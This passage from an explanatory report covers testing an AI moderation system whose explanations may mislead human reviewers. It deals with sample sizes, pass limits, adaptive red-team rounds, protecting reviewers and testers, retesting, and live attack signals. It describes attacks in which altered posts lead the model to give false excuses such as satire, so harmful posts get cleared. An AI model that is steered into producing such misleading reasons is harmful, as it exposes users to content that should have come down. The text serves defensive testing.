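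The posts also have to vary, as in the filter test, because running five posts through the system a hundred times each would show little about how it handles other posts.

A ten-point rise is also a fairly large effect. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations changed the share of correct decisions by only 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Detecting a four-point rise, from 15 to 19 percent, would take about 1,380 independent decisions per group, or 2,690 after allowing for the same correlation. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper limits, because studies that happen to find large effects are more likely to be published. They also advise against estimating the expected effect from a small pilot.

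### The extra effect needs a larger test

The 482 decisions are enough to compare C with D, but not to measure the extra effect, which statisticians call an interaction, because it combines four uncertain percentages instead of two. If the true rates match the third row of the earlier table, the test needs about 447 independent decisions per group. The design effect raises this to about 870 per group, or roughly 3,490 in total from 175 reviewers.

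If explanations also mislead reviewers about original posts, the test needs many more decisions. Suppose explanations raise the error rate by 5 percentage points on original posts and 10 on altered ones. The extra effect on altered posts is then only 5 points, and detecting it takes about 3,700 decisions per group.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, assumes an interaction half as large as the main effect. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect then has only a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction. If the interaction does turn out statistically significant, its estimated size will on average be more than three times too large.

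A common mistake, described by the research methods blog Data Colada, is to test D against C and B against A separately, then declare an attack if only the first difference is significant. A rise of 8 points might be significant and a rise of 6 might not, although the two are nearly the same. The test has to estimate the difference between the two rises directly.

*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) covers medical trials with this four-group structure. It advises researchers to decide beforehand whether the interaction is their main question and, if so, to base the sample size on it and report the estimate with its confidence interval.

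A smaller test may be enough. The platform could show one group the altered post with its own explanation, and another group the same altered post with the explanation that the model wrote for the original. Because both groups would see the same post, comparing two percentages would measure the damage from the changed explanation. This test would give the correct answer for all four rows of the earlier table, and 482 decisions per group would be enough to detect a ten-point effect. It works only if the original's explanation still makes sense beside the altered post, as it probably would if the testers had just added a satire label. If they had reworded the whole post, the explanation might quote words that are no longer there.

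### Deciding what counts as a pass

A test that finds no significant effect does not show that the system is safe. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test of whether the effect of explanations depended on the AI being right. The estimated ratio was 0.83, where 1 means no difference, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.86. The data were therefore compatible with a large difference in either direction.

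The moderation test could easily end the same way. If all four groups made 482 decisions and wrongly cleared exactly 15 percent, the estimated extra effect would be zero, but its confidence interval would still extend about 9 percentage points on either side of zero.

A better rule is to set a limit on the tolerable effect in advance and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. In the earlier m + e × c example, where reviewers saw 20 of every 100 harmful posts, a limit of 5 percentage points would let at most one more harmful post per 100 stay up. If reviewers decided every case, the same limit would allow up to five more, so the platform should choose a lower limit.

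The four-group test needs about 3,100 decisions per group for a system with no extra effect to have an 80 percent chance of passing at a 5-point limit. The two-group comparison needs about 1,560 per group. If the interval includes both zero and the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the platform should collect more data or withhold the explanations from reviewers.

The pass criteria should also limit wrong removals and set a maximum for each language.

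### Testers who adapt

Testing against a fixed list of attacks mostly measures how well the system handles those attacks. In the evasion tests by Jian and colleagues, moderators missed far more posts after twelve rounds of rewriting than at the start. Testers of the whole system should therefore also have several rounds to rewrite their attacks.

In most rounds, the testers should see only what a real poster would see, such as whether the post stays up. A second team could also read the system's explanations, to show what would happen if notices to users leaked them. The platform could then compare the two teams' results to see how much it gains by keeping explanations private. Each team should include people who speak the languages being tested and know their slang.

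After each session, NIST asked its testers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed. These records matter because one success in 200 attempts is a much smaller risk than one success in three. NIST also counted two kinds of failure: releasing something forbidden and withholding something allowed. Moderation testers need instructions to look for both kinds, so that the tests cover whitewashing and smearing.

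The search for attacks must be separate from the experiment that measures them. If testers try 200 alterations on a few reviewers each and keep the ten that did best, some of the ten will have succeeded by luck. The final experiment should therefore apply the chosen methods to new posts and show the altered posts to new reviewers, with no further changes once it starts.

### Protecting reviewers and test material

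A larger test gives a clearer answer but exposes more people to upsetting posts, and many of those people already have a difficult job. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups of moderators, one international and one in the United States. In each group, about 26 percent scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42 to 49 percent scored above the cut-off for depression.

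The amount of exposure and the workplace culture both seem to matter. Among the 160 moderators surveyed by Spence and DeMarco, those who saw distressing content daily reported more distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who rated their workplace culture worse had more symptoms of depression, and they recommend limits on daily exposure and more supportive teams. These findings are associations, so they don't prove that any particular change would prevent illness.

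Test cases should therefore replace some of a reviewer's normal work instead of adding to it. Reviewers should be able to skip a case or leave the test without penalty, and managers shouldn't see individual results. The platform can also choose the less demanding comparison where it suits the test, and avoid images unless the test is about them.

The testers need protection as well. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), people who attack AI systems for a living face extra strain because they role-play and help create the disturbing material. Testers can reduce this strain by altering existing posts instead of inventing threats. They can also develop an attack method against a milder rule, such as a ban on advertising, and use threats only in the final rounds. NIST did something similar when it used television spoilers as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. The final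 rounds are still necessary because a method that works against the milder rule may not work with threats.

The platform should run the test on a separate copy of the system, with invented people in place of real targets. Reviewers should know that some cases will be tests, but not which ones, and should get an explanation afterwards. A reviewer who takes a test threat seriously may try to suspend the account or alert the police, so the software has to intercept those actions. As with planted cases, it also has to keep the reviewers' decisions on tests out of the training data. Successful attack texts are useful to real attackers, so only people who need them should have access, and the published report should describe the weakness without quoting the texts.

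### Repeating the test

A pass applies only to the version of the system tested. A change to the model, its instructions, the thresholds, the written policy or the layout of the review screen can alter the result. A supplier may also update the model even if the platform changes nothing, as may have happened in Orenstein and Birman's bot-detection study.

Repeating the full experiment after every change would cost too much and expose too many reviewers. Instead, the platform can save a few hundred altered posts, run them through each new version several times, and count how many explanations contain a false reason. If the count rises, for example from 20 in 200 to 50 in 200, the platform should repeat the experiment with reviewers before release.

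A lower count is weaker evidence, because the new version may resist the saved attacks but fail against others. Each major model change therefore needs new rounds with adaptive testers. A change to the reviewers' screen needs a new test with them, even if the explanations stay the same.

### Signs of an attack in live data

After launch, the platform can continue a small version of the experiment by hiding the explanation in a random 2 percent of reviewed cases. With 2,000 cases a day, that gives about 1,200 a month. If reviewers normally clear 60 percent of cases, the clearance rate without explanations would have a margin of error of about 3 points. A gap of more than 3 points between the clearance rates with and without explanations would show that explanations were changing decisions. Experts would have to check a sample of cases to find out whether the explanations made those decisions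 better or worse.

A small attack would disappear in that average, so the platform should also look at narrower signs:

- Reviewers more often mark a post as harmful and then clear it after reading the explanation.
- One excuse suddenly becomes common in explanations, especially if the same words appear in the posts.
- Second reviewers who don't see the explanation overturn more clearances of one kind.
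- Several accounts post slightly different versions of the same text, as if to find out which ones stay up.

Suppose satire is normally the AI's stated reason for clearing about 40 posts a week, and one week the number rises to 70. If the cases were independent, the weekly count would usually vary by about 6, so chance would be an unlikely cause. But people copy each other, so a popular joke or an election could produce the same rise. The rise alone therefore doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to check the 70 posts.

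During that check, the platform can hide explanations for the affected kind of post and keep the week's decisions out of the training data. If experts find that reviewers wrongly cleared many of the posts, the platform should also review earlier clearances that relied on the same excuse, since the attack may have started before anyone noticed the rise.
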